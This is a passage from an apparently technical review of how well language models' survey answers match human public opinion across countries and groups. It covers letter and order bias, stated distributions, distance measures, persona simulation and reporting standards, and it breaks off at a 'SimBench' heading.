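The answers to single questions are less reassuring. About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians said sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model assigned that answer a probability of 0.8 percent by default and 73.9 percent when asked to answer as someone from Russia. It then assigned only 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", which 42.1 percent of Russians chose. Its written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

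A stereotype can raise a similarity score because a shift in the right direction can improve the score even when it goes too far. Suppose 60 percent of a country holds a view and a model's default answer assigns that view 10 percent. If naming the country pushes the model to 100 percent, its error falls from 50 points to 40, although its answer leaves out the 40 percent who disagree. A model that exaggerated national differences in this way on every question could improve its average score. Sometimes the direction was also wrong. Asked to answer as someone from Turkey, the model mostly disagreed that people are better off in a free market, while most Turkish respondents agreed.

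Models can also fail by varying their portrayals of different countries too little. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' portrayals of countries with survey values on six cultural dimensions. The portrayals of all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension. The study therefore adjusts its scores for the models' tendency to converge on a global average.

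In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) told five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to answer 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions as people from 15 countries. With a prompt adapted from earlier work, the average distance between the models' answers and the countries' answers was 6.14 times the average distance between one country's answers and another's. The ratio was still 1.94 after the researchers used an automatic tool to optimize the prompt on half of the questions. Another country's survey would therefore have predicted a country's answers better than any of these models did.

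That result need not contradict Durmus and colleagues, who measured which country the model was closest to. A model can be closest to Russia and still be far from every country. The second study's format also puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model gave a single whole-number answer while a country's figure averages many people's answers. Rounding probably explains only a small part of a ratio of 6.

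### Changing the language of the question

The third condition in the GlobalOpinionQA study translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country. Translation did not make the model's answers most similar to those of the language's speakers. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

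Poor translation is an unlikely explanation. The model had translated the questions itself, but native speakers on the research team rated samples of 100 translations between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5. In one case, the model answered in Turkish that people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, whereas 57 percent of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to prevent this. The model could give the majority's answer, since it chose that option when asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer.

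Liu, Kaneko and Chu found a clearer effect of language. They used the WVS's translated questionnaires in eight languages and chose ten countries where the survey had used only one language. They tried each language with three kinds of prompt: one that named no country, one that told the model to answer as someone from the country, and one that added five examples of the country's real answers. Switching from English to the local language made the model's answers match the country's more closely in more than 82 percent of 240 comparisons.

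The gains were modest. When the prompt named no country, the average score for China rose from 0.812 in English to 0.837 in Chinese, about as much as it rose when the English prompt named China. On a four-option question, a gain of 0.025 is equivalent to moving 7 or 8 percent of the answers by one step. The average gain was 0.019 across the seven countries where Spanish isn't the main language, but only 0.005 across Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and almost zero for Uruguay alone. Liu, Kaneko and Chu suggest that prompts in Spanish may produce answers that reflect an average of many Spanish-speaking countries.

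Both findings can be true, because a model's score for Russia can rise when the questions are in Russian and still be lower than its score for the United States. The later study also used newer models, official translations, and stated distributions instead of option probabilities, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

It is also unclear whether the language effect is specific to individual countries. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that, for most of its four models, answers matched a country somewhat better when the prompt was in that country's language. The correlation between matching language and alignment reached 0.37 for EuroLLM, a model trained mainly on European text. But the pattern was largely that answers to English, Czech and German prompts fit Western surveys better than surveys from Iran or China, which could be a regional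 effect. Testing several countries per language can separate country-specific effects from regional ones. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) sets up such a test with 101 WVS questions, including Arabic prompts for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco and Spanish prompts for Argentina, Colombia and Mexico.

### Which countries newer models match

Liu, Kaneko and Chu also made the broadest comparison of countries, covering 66 countries and territories in the seventh wave of the WVS (2017–2022). They kept 144 opinion questions and dropped those about facts, personal experience or the respondent's own country. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but only 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. Although DeepSeek-R1 is a Chinese model, its answers were no closer to those of Chinese respondents than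 the answers of other developers' models were.

The model was prompted to write out percentages based on its "understanding of how humans may respond", so these are not default answers in the sense used for OpinionQA. A perfect answer would describe humanity as a whole, so the scores show which countries resemble the model's estimate of how humans respond. Its default answers might resemble those of different countries.

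Some countries are also easier to match because their people answer much as people do elsewhere. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how well the average human distribution matched each country. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia scored high with DeepSeek-R1, but the human average matched them better. The model matched the United States about as well as the human average did, did better for some developed countries, and did worse for most others, including Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. Three of the eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, did not beat the human average for any country. The Western lean therefore remains under this fairer comparison, but the high score for Mongolia no longer suggests a particular affinity.

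Liu, Kaneko and Chu also compared survey waves, using 75 questions that appeared in waves 5, 6 and 7. Models matched wave 7, the most recent, best. The researchers suggest that contemporary feedback and the growth of online text explain this. But for each model, they included only countries whose wave 7 answers it matched about as well as the human average did. This selection favours wave 7, so the trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The wave 7 answers are also now at least four years old.

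### What a country label leaves out

A country's answer distribution shows how much its people disagree but not who disagrees with whom. A 60/40 split could be between cities and villages, between religions, or within households. Studies that reduce a country to its average answer also lose the amount of disagreement, because a country where everyone is moderate can have the same average as one split between two extremes.

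One way to judge how well a country label predicts people's answers is to divide the variance of those answers into two parts. The between-country part, B, is the variance of national averages around the overall average. The within-country part, W, is the variance of individuals' answers around their own country's average. The share that country explains is B/(B + W). Suppose national averages on a ten-point question have a standard deviation of 1, and answers within each country have a standard deviation of 2.5. Country then explains 1/(1 + 6.25), or about 14 percent, of the variance. Two of these countries could have clearly different averages even though most of the variation is between people in the same country.

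Researchers disagree about how large this share is for values in general. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues, who argue that nations are strong cultural units.

Wightman and colleagues compared ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek with respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The models answered 47 value and opinion questions in English, 20 times each. The researchers measured how close each model's most common answers were to those of every respondent. They then tested how well country and 15 personal characteristics, such as education, income, occupation and religion, predicted that closeness.

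Country alone explained about as much of the variation as all 15 characteristics together. Combining country with the characteristics explained substantially more than either did alone, and their relative importance depended on the questions. The researchers also reweighted the respondents and found that countries' different mixes of these characteristics could not account for the gaps in their scores. Models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated people and of people in more Western countries. Country is therefore informative, but a national score will be too high for some residents and too low for others.

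This study measures how close people's answers are to a model's, not the values themselves. Two people on opposite sides of a model's answer can be equally close to it, so the result can't settle the dispute over how much values vary within countries.

The study does help with another worry, contamination. The WVS and its published results have been available for decades, so models may have learned them in training. The European Social Survey is also public, but researchers have used it much less to test models. The study found a similar lean toward richer, Western groups with this survey, so the lean is less likely to come from the WVS alone.

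### Translation and coverage

The surveys limit what a comparison between countries can show. The WVS requires a representative sample of at least 1,200 adults per country, enough for a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points on a question that splits 60/40. A sample of 1,200 is adequate for a national figure but too small to show much about individual regions or religious groups in a large country. Organizers translate the questionnaire into every language that is the first language of at least 15 percent of the population, so some minorities have to answer in a second language.

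Pew did not ask every question from its international surveys in every country. Khan and colleagues found only 180 four-point questions in GlobalOpinionQA with complete answers from 15 countries. Two countries' scores in the original study may therefore be based on quite different questions.

A faithfully translated question may still measure something different in another country. Survey researchers use the term measurement invariance when people with the same underlying attitude give the same answer wherever they live. Wightman and colleagues cite Alemán and Woods, who found that the WVS's broad value scales lack this property outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Low scores for Egypt or Myanmar could therefore partly reflect questions that measure something different there. This objection applies most to scales that combine several answers, and less to a plain question about a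 policy.

Some researchers use other labels alongside country or in place of it. Zhao and colleagues turned the WVS answers of 93,278 people into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a person's characteristics with a question and an answer. For a smaller test, they took 36 questions and grouped people by continent, urban or rural residence, and education. They rescaled answers to run from 0 to 1 and counted the questions on which a model's answer distribution was within a Wasserstein distance of 0.2 of the human one. GPT-3.5 Turbo met this threshold on 75.0 percent of questions and Mixtral-8x7B on 72.2 percent. The much smaller Vicuna and Alpaca met it on 25.0 and 11.1 percent, lower than a uniform distribution over the answer options would score. Giving the models a person's country, urban or rural residence, and education improved the answers of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral but worsened those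 of the two smaller models.

In *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) applied the same test to invented people. They defined ten cultural variables, including religiosity, trust, happiness and national pride, and had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. The model then answered the 36 questions as each persona. It also assigned each persona a continent, residence and education, which determined the human group the persona was compared with.

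The alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.792 across 45 groups. The distance was below 0.4 on 90 percent of questions but below 0.2 on only 57 percent. Two other models scored 0.780 and 0.782.

These scores are weak evidence that the personas resemble real populations. Every combination of values counts equally, however rare it is among real people, and about 35 percent of the personas in the comparison were university-educated city dwellers in Europe. The personas' stated attitudes also come from the same survey as the test questions. The test set has only five people's answers per group for each question. If the true split on a yes/no question is 60/40, a model that predicts it exactly will still differ from a sample of five by 17 percentage points on average. The personas are labelled by continent, so a good score for "Asia" doesn't show whether a model can distinguish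 Japan from Pakistan.

### How reliable the scores are

The studies so far assume that a model's answers are reasonably stable. Khan and colleagues tested this on the 180 GlobalOpinionQA questions by reversing the order of the options, or by asking for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

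This is a serious problem for claims about a model's answer to a particular question, but it affects the broad ranking of countries less. Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options and reached largely the same conclusions. Liu, Kaneko and Chu varied the option order and the examples in their prompts, and the new country scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.97 or higher. But part of that stability comes from the human data, because a country with unusual opinions will score low no matter how the model's answers shift.

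Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined a popular way of presenting such results, the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. The map uses ten survey questions to place countries on two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Earlier researchers had placed GPT models on it near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad tried 12 models with 30 versions of the prompt, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. For each model and question, they calculated

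noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models

with every spread measured as a standard deviation. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases, or 42 percent, and reached 5.56 in the worst. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Two models refused too many questions to be placed at all.

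The Western lean held up better than the exact positions. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that could be placed fell in the self-expression half of the map, including those from Chinese developers. The ratio also makes the results look worse for measuring this lean, because its signal is the difference between models. A group of models that all leaned strongly toward the West would get a high ratio because they agreed. A ratio above 1 means that the question can't reliably tell one model from another, not that the models' shared distance from, say, Egypt is noise.

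Ten questions are also a narrow basis for calling a model culturally close to a country. Khan and colleagues grouped 65 countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, then tried to recover the groups from fewer dimensions. Using only one or two, they did little better than chance, both with human data and with models' imitations of the countries. Even among people, then, a match on family values may be weak evidence of a match on attitudes to authority.

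Repeated sampling solves part of the problem. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* found that taking only a model's most likely answer misestimates both its average fit and its distribution, and that stable estimates needed about 100 samples per question. The number of samples matters more for some models than others. In the 20 runs by Wightman and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 gave an answer other than its most common one 25 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

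Collecting more samples can't correct for a question that forces a choice. Earlier researchers asked GPT-4o to choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favored some nationalities. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", it chose the midpoint every time.

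## Controlled tests of the measuring method

A model's score depends on the order and labels of the answer options, on how researchers turn the model's output into percentages, and on the distance measure they choose. Any of these could make a model look closer to one group than another for reasons unrelated to opinions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models a survey of factual questions to see how large such effects are.

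The researchers took 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, in which the U.S. Census Bureau asks about topics such as sex, education, health insurance and income. The public file holds the answers of about 3.2 million people, so sampling noise is negligible. The researchers tested both base and post-trained models, with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, using OpinionQA's prompt style and its method of reading option probabilities.

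People's answers to these questions range from evenly split to lopsided. The sexes are almost equal in number, for example, but most people have not given birth in the past 12 months. The researchers measured evenness with normalized entropy,

H = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where k is the number of options and pᵢ is the share choosing option i. It is 1 when every option is equally popular and 0 when everyone chooses the same one. With the options in the Census Bureau's order, each base model's answers were about equally even on every question, whatever the question asked. Larger models gave more even answers than smaller ones. The content of the questions seemed to have little influence.

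### The bias toward the letter A

The researchers then presented each question with its options in every possible order, while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. (They capped this at 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options, and at 50 for OpenAI's models, which cost money to query.) They defined a model's bias toward the letter A as

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the probability of the letter A, averaged over all orders. Every answer takes the letter A equally often, so a model that responded only to content would have a bias of zero.

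Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80 percent when A means "yes" and 70 percent when A means "no". It gives A 75 percent on average, so its A-bias is 0.25. The probability of "yes" is 80 percent in one order and 30 percent in the other, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the average, 55 percent, the adjusted response. A study that used only one order would have reported a large majority for "yes" or for "no", depending on the order.

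All 43 models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer often gave A nearly all the probability. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, would seem to represent a population with far too many women or far too few, depending on the order of the options in the question about sex.

In another experiment on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters and the positions separately. The letter usually had a stronger effect than being listed first, especially in small models. When they replaced the label B with I, small models favored I instead of A, which supports their guess that the models favor letters that often begin an English sentence. Labels such as R, S and N weakened the letter bias somewhat but strengthened the effect of position, so researchers have to average over orders even if they change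 the labels.

### Why evenly split groups look well represented

After this adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, at every model size. A model that always chose A would also produce exactly uniform adjusted answers, because each answer would be labelled A equally often. A uniform adjusted response is therefore better read as a sign that the model is not responding to the content than as a moderate opinion.

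A uniform responder still gets very different scores for different groups. The table compares a 50/50 answer with two invented groups.

| Group's split (%) | Normalized entropy | Distance from 50/50 | OpinionQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 55/45 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If a model chooses every answer with equal probability, its answers reflect no opinion, yet it seems to represent a group whose answers are evenly spread far better than one whose answers are concentrated. Over a whole survey, its scores will rank groups by how evenly their answers are spread across the options.

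Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this ranking in the census data, and again with the questions and groups from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. It offers a simple explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the groups with the most even answers in the income, ideology and religion categories. Every model matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, and these groups have the least even answers in the age and marital status categories. Evenness also explains why base models matched older people poorly before crowdworkers had rated any of the models' answers.

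The evidence is weaker for large post-trained models, whose adjusted answers varied more from question to question. Post-training brought answers closer to the census for models with more than 70 billion parameters, but not consistently for smaller ones. On the OpinionQA questions, the unadjusted scores of Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models, which had used the most training compute of those tested, did not follow how evenly the groups' answers were spread.

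GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than it seems, because a model can be closer to uniform than to people and still predict people's answers much better than a uniform responder would. Suppose 90 percent of people answer "no" to a yes-or-no question and a model puts 65 percent on "no". The model is 15 points from uniform and 25 points from the people, but a uniform responder would be 40 points from the people.

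Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also left OpenAI's models out of their opinion-poll reruns because of the cost. They suggest that the liberal lean of OpenAI's feedback-trained models could be another artifact, but they did not test this directly on opinion data.

### Option probabilities, sequences and stated distributions

If option probabilities respond so strongly to letters, another way of asking might give better results. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the option probabilities, asking the model for a sequence of 30 answers such as "ABBBA...", and asking it to state the distribution.

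The first test used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads and asked the model to simulate flips. The probabilities the model assigned to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt, while the sequence of flips it generated and the distribution it stated were much closer. Because the prompt contained the correct answer, missing knowledge could not have caused the error.

Meister and colleagues then tested five post-trained models on survey questions, with prompts that named a group. Some prompts also gave the group's real answers to up to five other questions. They scored the results by total variation distance,

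TV = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where p is the group's distribution and q is the model's. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. The researchers avoided the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used, because it can be infinite when one side gives an option zero probability and the other does not. That often happens when few people answer a question.

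The table shows GPT-4's average error on three datasets, with the uniform baseline for comparison.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Option probabilities | 0.550 |
| Uniform baseline | 0.363 |
| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 |
| Option probabilities after flattening | 0.273 |
| Stated distribution | 0.229 |

GPT-4 does much worse than a uniform responder when measured by one method and much better when measured by another. The option probabilities did poorly mainly because one or two options received nearly all of the probability. If a group splits 40/30/20/10, a model that puts everything on the most popular answer has an error of 0.6, while a uniform responder has an error of 0.2. Flattening GPT-4's probabilities without changing their ranking halved its error. But Meister and colleagues chose the amount of flattening that best fit the human answers, which a researcher without those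 answers could not do. Flattening also barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose error fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

The sequence is also at a disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the group's true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. The stated distribution was more accurate for all five models, and rounding probably does not fully explain its advantage. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the sequence's error was 44 percent larger than the stated distribution's.

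Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested base models, averaged over answer orders, and found answers that were too even, close to uniform. Meister and colleagues tested post-trained models and found answers that were too concentrated. The difference in results probably comes from the models and the averaging.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, traced the concentration of answers through post-training. They told models to choose among options with given probabilities and measured how far 200 answers fell from the target. For OLMo-2, whose developers released a version from each stage of training, the average error was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. When told to choose A 70 percent of the time, GPT-4o chose A all 200 times, although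 it could write out the 70/30 split correctly.

The same gap appeared on 100 OpinionQA questions. GPT-4o answered each question once as each of 100 personas, and the combined answers had an error of 0.46. A single distribution stated by the model had an error of 0.22. Stated distributions also had a lower error on the 25 questions where they were least accurate, at 0.34 against 0.49 for the personas. Replacing the personas with ones based on the poll's actual respondents did not help.

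*BehaviorBench* (2026) compared stated distributions with repeated answers on nine tasks and found that stated distributions were usually more accurate. The main exceptions were models trained on records of human behavior. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second with repeated answers and last with stated distributions.

### Book preferences and human guesses

Meister and colleagues used subsets of OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, along with a new dataset, NYT Book Opinions. For the new dataset, they took 235 books from a *New York Times* list of the best books of recent decades. They showed each of 346 people summaries of 26 books and asked how likely they would be to read each one, on a four-point scale. Respondents were labelled by party and sex.

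The dataset tests whether a model can predict tastes only indirectly connected with politics. Republicans were keener than Democrats on a book of stories by a former Marine who served in Iraq, and Democrats were keener on Barack Obama's memoir. The ratings were also new, so a model could not have memorized them from a published poll.

With a persona prompt, the models overestimated how likely Democrats were to read a book. On average, they put 13 percent of simulated Democrats in the "very unlikely" category, compared with 33 percent of real Democrats, and 25 percent in "very likely", compared with 12 percent. The gap was much smaller when the prompt included real ratings of other books.

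The scores for individual books are noisy because each book had only about 18 ratings from each party. If a group's answers were spread fairly evenly over the four options, a perfect estimate of its true distribution would still differ from a sample of 18 by about 0.16 on average. Several models had errors of 0.21 to 0.24 on the book data when the prompt named no group, so much of that error may be sampling noise.

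Meister and colleagues also paid people to estimate the distributions for the American questions and the books. Their estimates had an average error of 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated distributions. The researchers do not consider this a great success for GPT-4, because people are known to be poor judges of what the other party thinks. A model that estimates opinions better than ordinary people can still be an inadequate substitute for a poll.

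### What a stated distribution describes

A stated distribution is an estimate of what other people say, so it can be accurate even if the model would answer the question differently itself. *Speak vs. Know* measured how often stated distributions and model answers differ by asking three open-weight models to answer World Values Survey questions as people from 66 countries and territories. The most likely answer according to the stated distribution differed from the most likely answer according to the option probabilities on 37 percent of the questions. Letter bias in the option probabilities may explain some of the disagreement, but a high score for a stated distribution doesn't show how the model answers.

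Option probabilities and stated distributions identified people's most common answer about equally well, but stated distributions scored higher because their shape was closer to that of people's answers. Across six models and three other datasets, normalized entropy averaged 0.75 for people, 0.32 for option probabilities and 0.85 for stated distributions.

Stated distributions are thus slightly too even, so the objection about evenly split groups applies here too. When the prompt named no country, the distributions stated by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct matched Mongolia second best among the 66 countries and territories, although the model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers to the survey are close to uniform.

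*Speak vs. Know* proposes a weighted average of the stated distribution and the option probabilities, with weights chosen so that the answer with the highest option probability usually stays the most likely. The average agreed with that answer 95.6 percent of the time, up from 71.6 percent for the stated distribution alone, but its total variation distance from human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. With the average, Mongolia fell from second place to tenth for OLMo. The average is a reasonable compromise, but any letter bias in the option probabilities would carry over into it.

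### Answers in free text

The free-text interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues avoid letter bias because the models never see the options. The researchers collected 100 replies to each of the 59 questions, and a judge model sorted them into Pew's categories. They also asked the same models for stated distributions. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers over the seven conditions. The uniform baseline was 0.271.

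| Model | Free text, base | Free text, post-trained | Stated, base | Stated, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were better when the researchers added up individual answers, and post-trained models were usually better at stating a distribution. Claude Opus 4.6, for which no base version is available, stated the most accurate distributions, with an error of 0.142. Researchers who tested only post-trained models by adding up individual answers would conclude that language models are poor at reproducing opinions, but they would get more encouraging results if they asked the same models for percentages.

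The judge model makes errors. It agreed with a human annotator on 74 percent of 200 replies (a kappa of 0.66). It could assign an option to between 79 and 87 percent of the base models' replies, depending on the model, and the researchers left out the rest. If the excluded replies would have favored particular options, the distributions would be slightly off. The gap between base and post-trained models in free text is probably too large for this to explain. The researchers also found the same advantage for base models when they measured option probabilities.

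### How the distance measure can reverse a verdict

In the earlier example of a group that splits 40/30/20/10, the model that answered 10/60/20/10 was closer to the group than a uniform responder on Wasserstein distance (0.3 against 0.5) but farther on total variation distance (0.3 against 0.2). Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences across the options. The model differs from the group by 30 points on each of the first two options, and the uniform responder differs by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points.

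The same reversal happened in the interviews by Grief-Albert and colleagues. The Olmo-3 32B base model had an average Wasserstein distance of 0.443, well below the uniform baseline's 0.582, but its total variation distance was 0.274, slightly above the baseline's 0.271. Across seven conditions, the three base models beat the baseline in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance but in only 11 by total variation distance, so their answers were often near the right option but not on it.

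Wasserstein distance suits options with a natural order better, though it treats every step on the scale as equally large. Total variation distance is the better choice for unordered options, such as religious affiliations, because their positions in the list have no meaning. The two measures are identical when a question has only two options. By either measure, the base models' free-text answers were closer to people's than the post-trained models' answers were.

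### Order effects in newer models

The models in the census study are now old, and recent tests show that the effect of option order depends heavily on the model. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer in a general knowledge test from A to B, C and D. When models answered directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking models to reason step by step usually reduced the gap, and models that reason at length before answering had almost none. But some large models had wider gaps in other languages. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, which matters for studies that translate their questions.

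Opinion questions could be more vulnerable to order effects than these knowledge questions, because they have no correct answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes order effects to a model's uncertainty between its top choices. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects on OpinionQA questions in every small open-weight model it tested. It also found that two-point scales fit people's answers much worse than scales with four or more points. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, by about a fifth of the scale. Order effects in surveys of people are generally modest.

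Larger and newer models can still be sensitive to the order of answer options. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) audited six models and found mostly small order effects, but GPT-5-mini's answers moved by as much as 23.3 percentage points toward the last option in yes/no questions. In another format, they moved 15.8 points toward the first option. Because the direction can change with the format, researchers cannot correct for order effects by subtracting a fixed amount.

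An average can also stay stable while individual answers change. A test of social bias let the Korean model either answer each question or say that the answer was unknown. Using one fixed order for the options changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8 percent of the items switched between an answer and "unknown" when the order changed. This is consistent with the GlobalOpinionQA results, where changes in format often altered single answers but had much less effect on the ranking of countries.

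The order of the questions also affects the answers. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gave a whole questionnaire to 1,144 personas played by Gemini, Google's model. Up to 14 percent of the personas changed their answer to a question when the questionnaire was repeated in the same order, and up to 32 percent did when the order was random. The average error against the real survey fell only from 16.8 to 14.8 points, and no overestimate became an underestimate or vice versa.

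Removing a model's bias toward certain answer letters or positions does not necessarily make its answers resemble people's. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), personas chose between two unlabeled statements in random order. Averaged over eight Korean survey questions, the answers from six recent models still differed from the population's by 23 to 31 percentage points. For GPT-6-sol, the mismatch remained when the original questionnaire was used.

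Jang, Kim and Lee randomly varied the order of the options, the wording and the placement of the persona from one call to the next, which reduced the error of GPT-4o's combined answers from 0.46 to 0.36. The answers also reflected differences between Democrats and Republicans somewhat better, so added noise alone did not explain the improvement.

### Which early findings survive

The ranking of groups by how closely base models match their opinions is the weakest of the early findings. Base models appeared close to moderates, Protestants, Catholics and people with lower incomes, but a model with no opinions would produce the same result on the same questions. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about whose views are common in the training text.

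The finding that post-trained models lean Democratic is better supported. Evenly split groups appear closer to a model when its answers are near uniform, but text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. A model that chose between two options at random, but always with full confidence, would have an average distance of 0.5 from both a group that splits 90/10 and one that splits 55/45. The uniform baseline is not always closer to Democrats, either. On the 59 economic questions used by Grief-Albert and colleagues, its Wasserstein distance was 0.712 from Democrats and 0.503 from Republicans, so a model that favored no option would appear to lean Republican.

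The left–right scale used by Aldahoul and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since random answers should put a model near the middle of the scale, not beside strong Democrats. Letter bias could still change the size of the lean in studies that present the answer options in only one order. A lean on a single question is weak evidence until someone has repeated the question with its options reordered.

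The finding that post-training narrows a model's answers also holds up. The narrowing appears in option probabilities, in free text and across successive versions of OLMo-2. But a model whose own answers are narrow can often still describe a realistic spread of opinion.

The Western lean in international surveys remains, but a country's exact rank is not very informative. Some high rankings, such as Mongolia's, come largely from evenly spread answers. When *Speak vs. Know* replaced stated distributions with its mixture, Mongolia fell by an average of 11 places across six models, while the Netherlands rose by 15 and Germany by 12. The scores of English-speaking countries barely changed. The Philippines and Malaysia also rose, so the correction did not favor only Western countries. The poor match with countries such as Egypt and Myanmar appears with several methods.

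### What a study needs to report

The right measuring method depends on the claim being tested. A claim about whose opinions a model expresses should be tested with its default answers, collected without naming a group. A claim that the model can predict a group's answers can be tested by asking it to state their distribution. A claim that it can stand in for respondents requires repeated individual answers.

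Readers also need enough information to rule out the artifacts described above:

- Results averaged over several option orders, along with the share of individual answers that change. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, considers reordering the only workable remedy when a company's interface returns only text.
- The probability that fell on the answer letters, or the share of free-text replies that a judge could classify, together with the judge's agreement with people.
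- The uniform baseline's score for every group. If the baseline ranks the groups in the same order as the model does, the ranking is not evidence of whose opinions the model shares.
- The error that a perfect model would have because of sampling noise, which can be most of the measured error when a group has only 18 members.
- Results on both Wasserstein and total variation distance when the options are ordered, especially if the model is close to the uniform baseline.

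## Tests of imitating named groups

Researchers began asking models to answer as particular people the year before OpinionQA appeared. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote short first-person backstories from the recorded traits of respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of voters. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, complete each backstory with a vote for president, and called the result a silicon sample.

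"Out of One, Many" tests whether GPT-3 has "algorithmic fidelity", which means that the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in its answers match the links in many different human groups. A model could get the national vote right and still lack algorithmic fidelity if it had regular churchgoers and atheists vote alike.

According to *AI-generated survey data*, a set of research notes, the early simulated votes correlated with people's actual votes at 0.90 to 0.94 over three election years. These are tetrachoric correlations, which assume that a continuous scale underlies each either/or choice and are usually higher than ordinary correlations. The strength of association between pairs of variables, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed from the human data by 0.026 on average.

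Predicting votes is an easy test because a backstory that mentions someone's party reveals most of the answer. A model that had learned only that Republicans vote for Republicans would do well.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo personas based on real ANES respondents and asked how warmly each felt toward various social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but the ratings varied too little between personas, and the relationships between people's traits and their feelings were often wrong. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, note that the study's results also changed as OpenAI updated the model and got worse when the personas left out party and ideology. They also complain that later researchers tend to cite the study for its accurate averages.

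Too little variation makes simulated results look more certain than they are. Suppose real ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30 and simulated ratings have one of 15. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the average is 0.95 points for the real ratings and 0.47 for the simulated ones. A researcher who treated the simulated ratings as real data would find "significant" differences that a real survey of the same size could not detect.

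### SimBench

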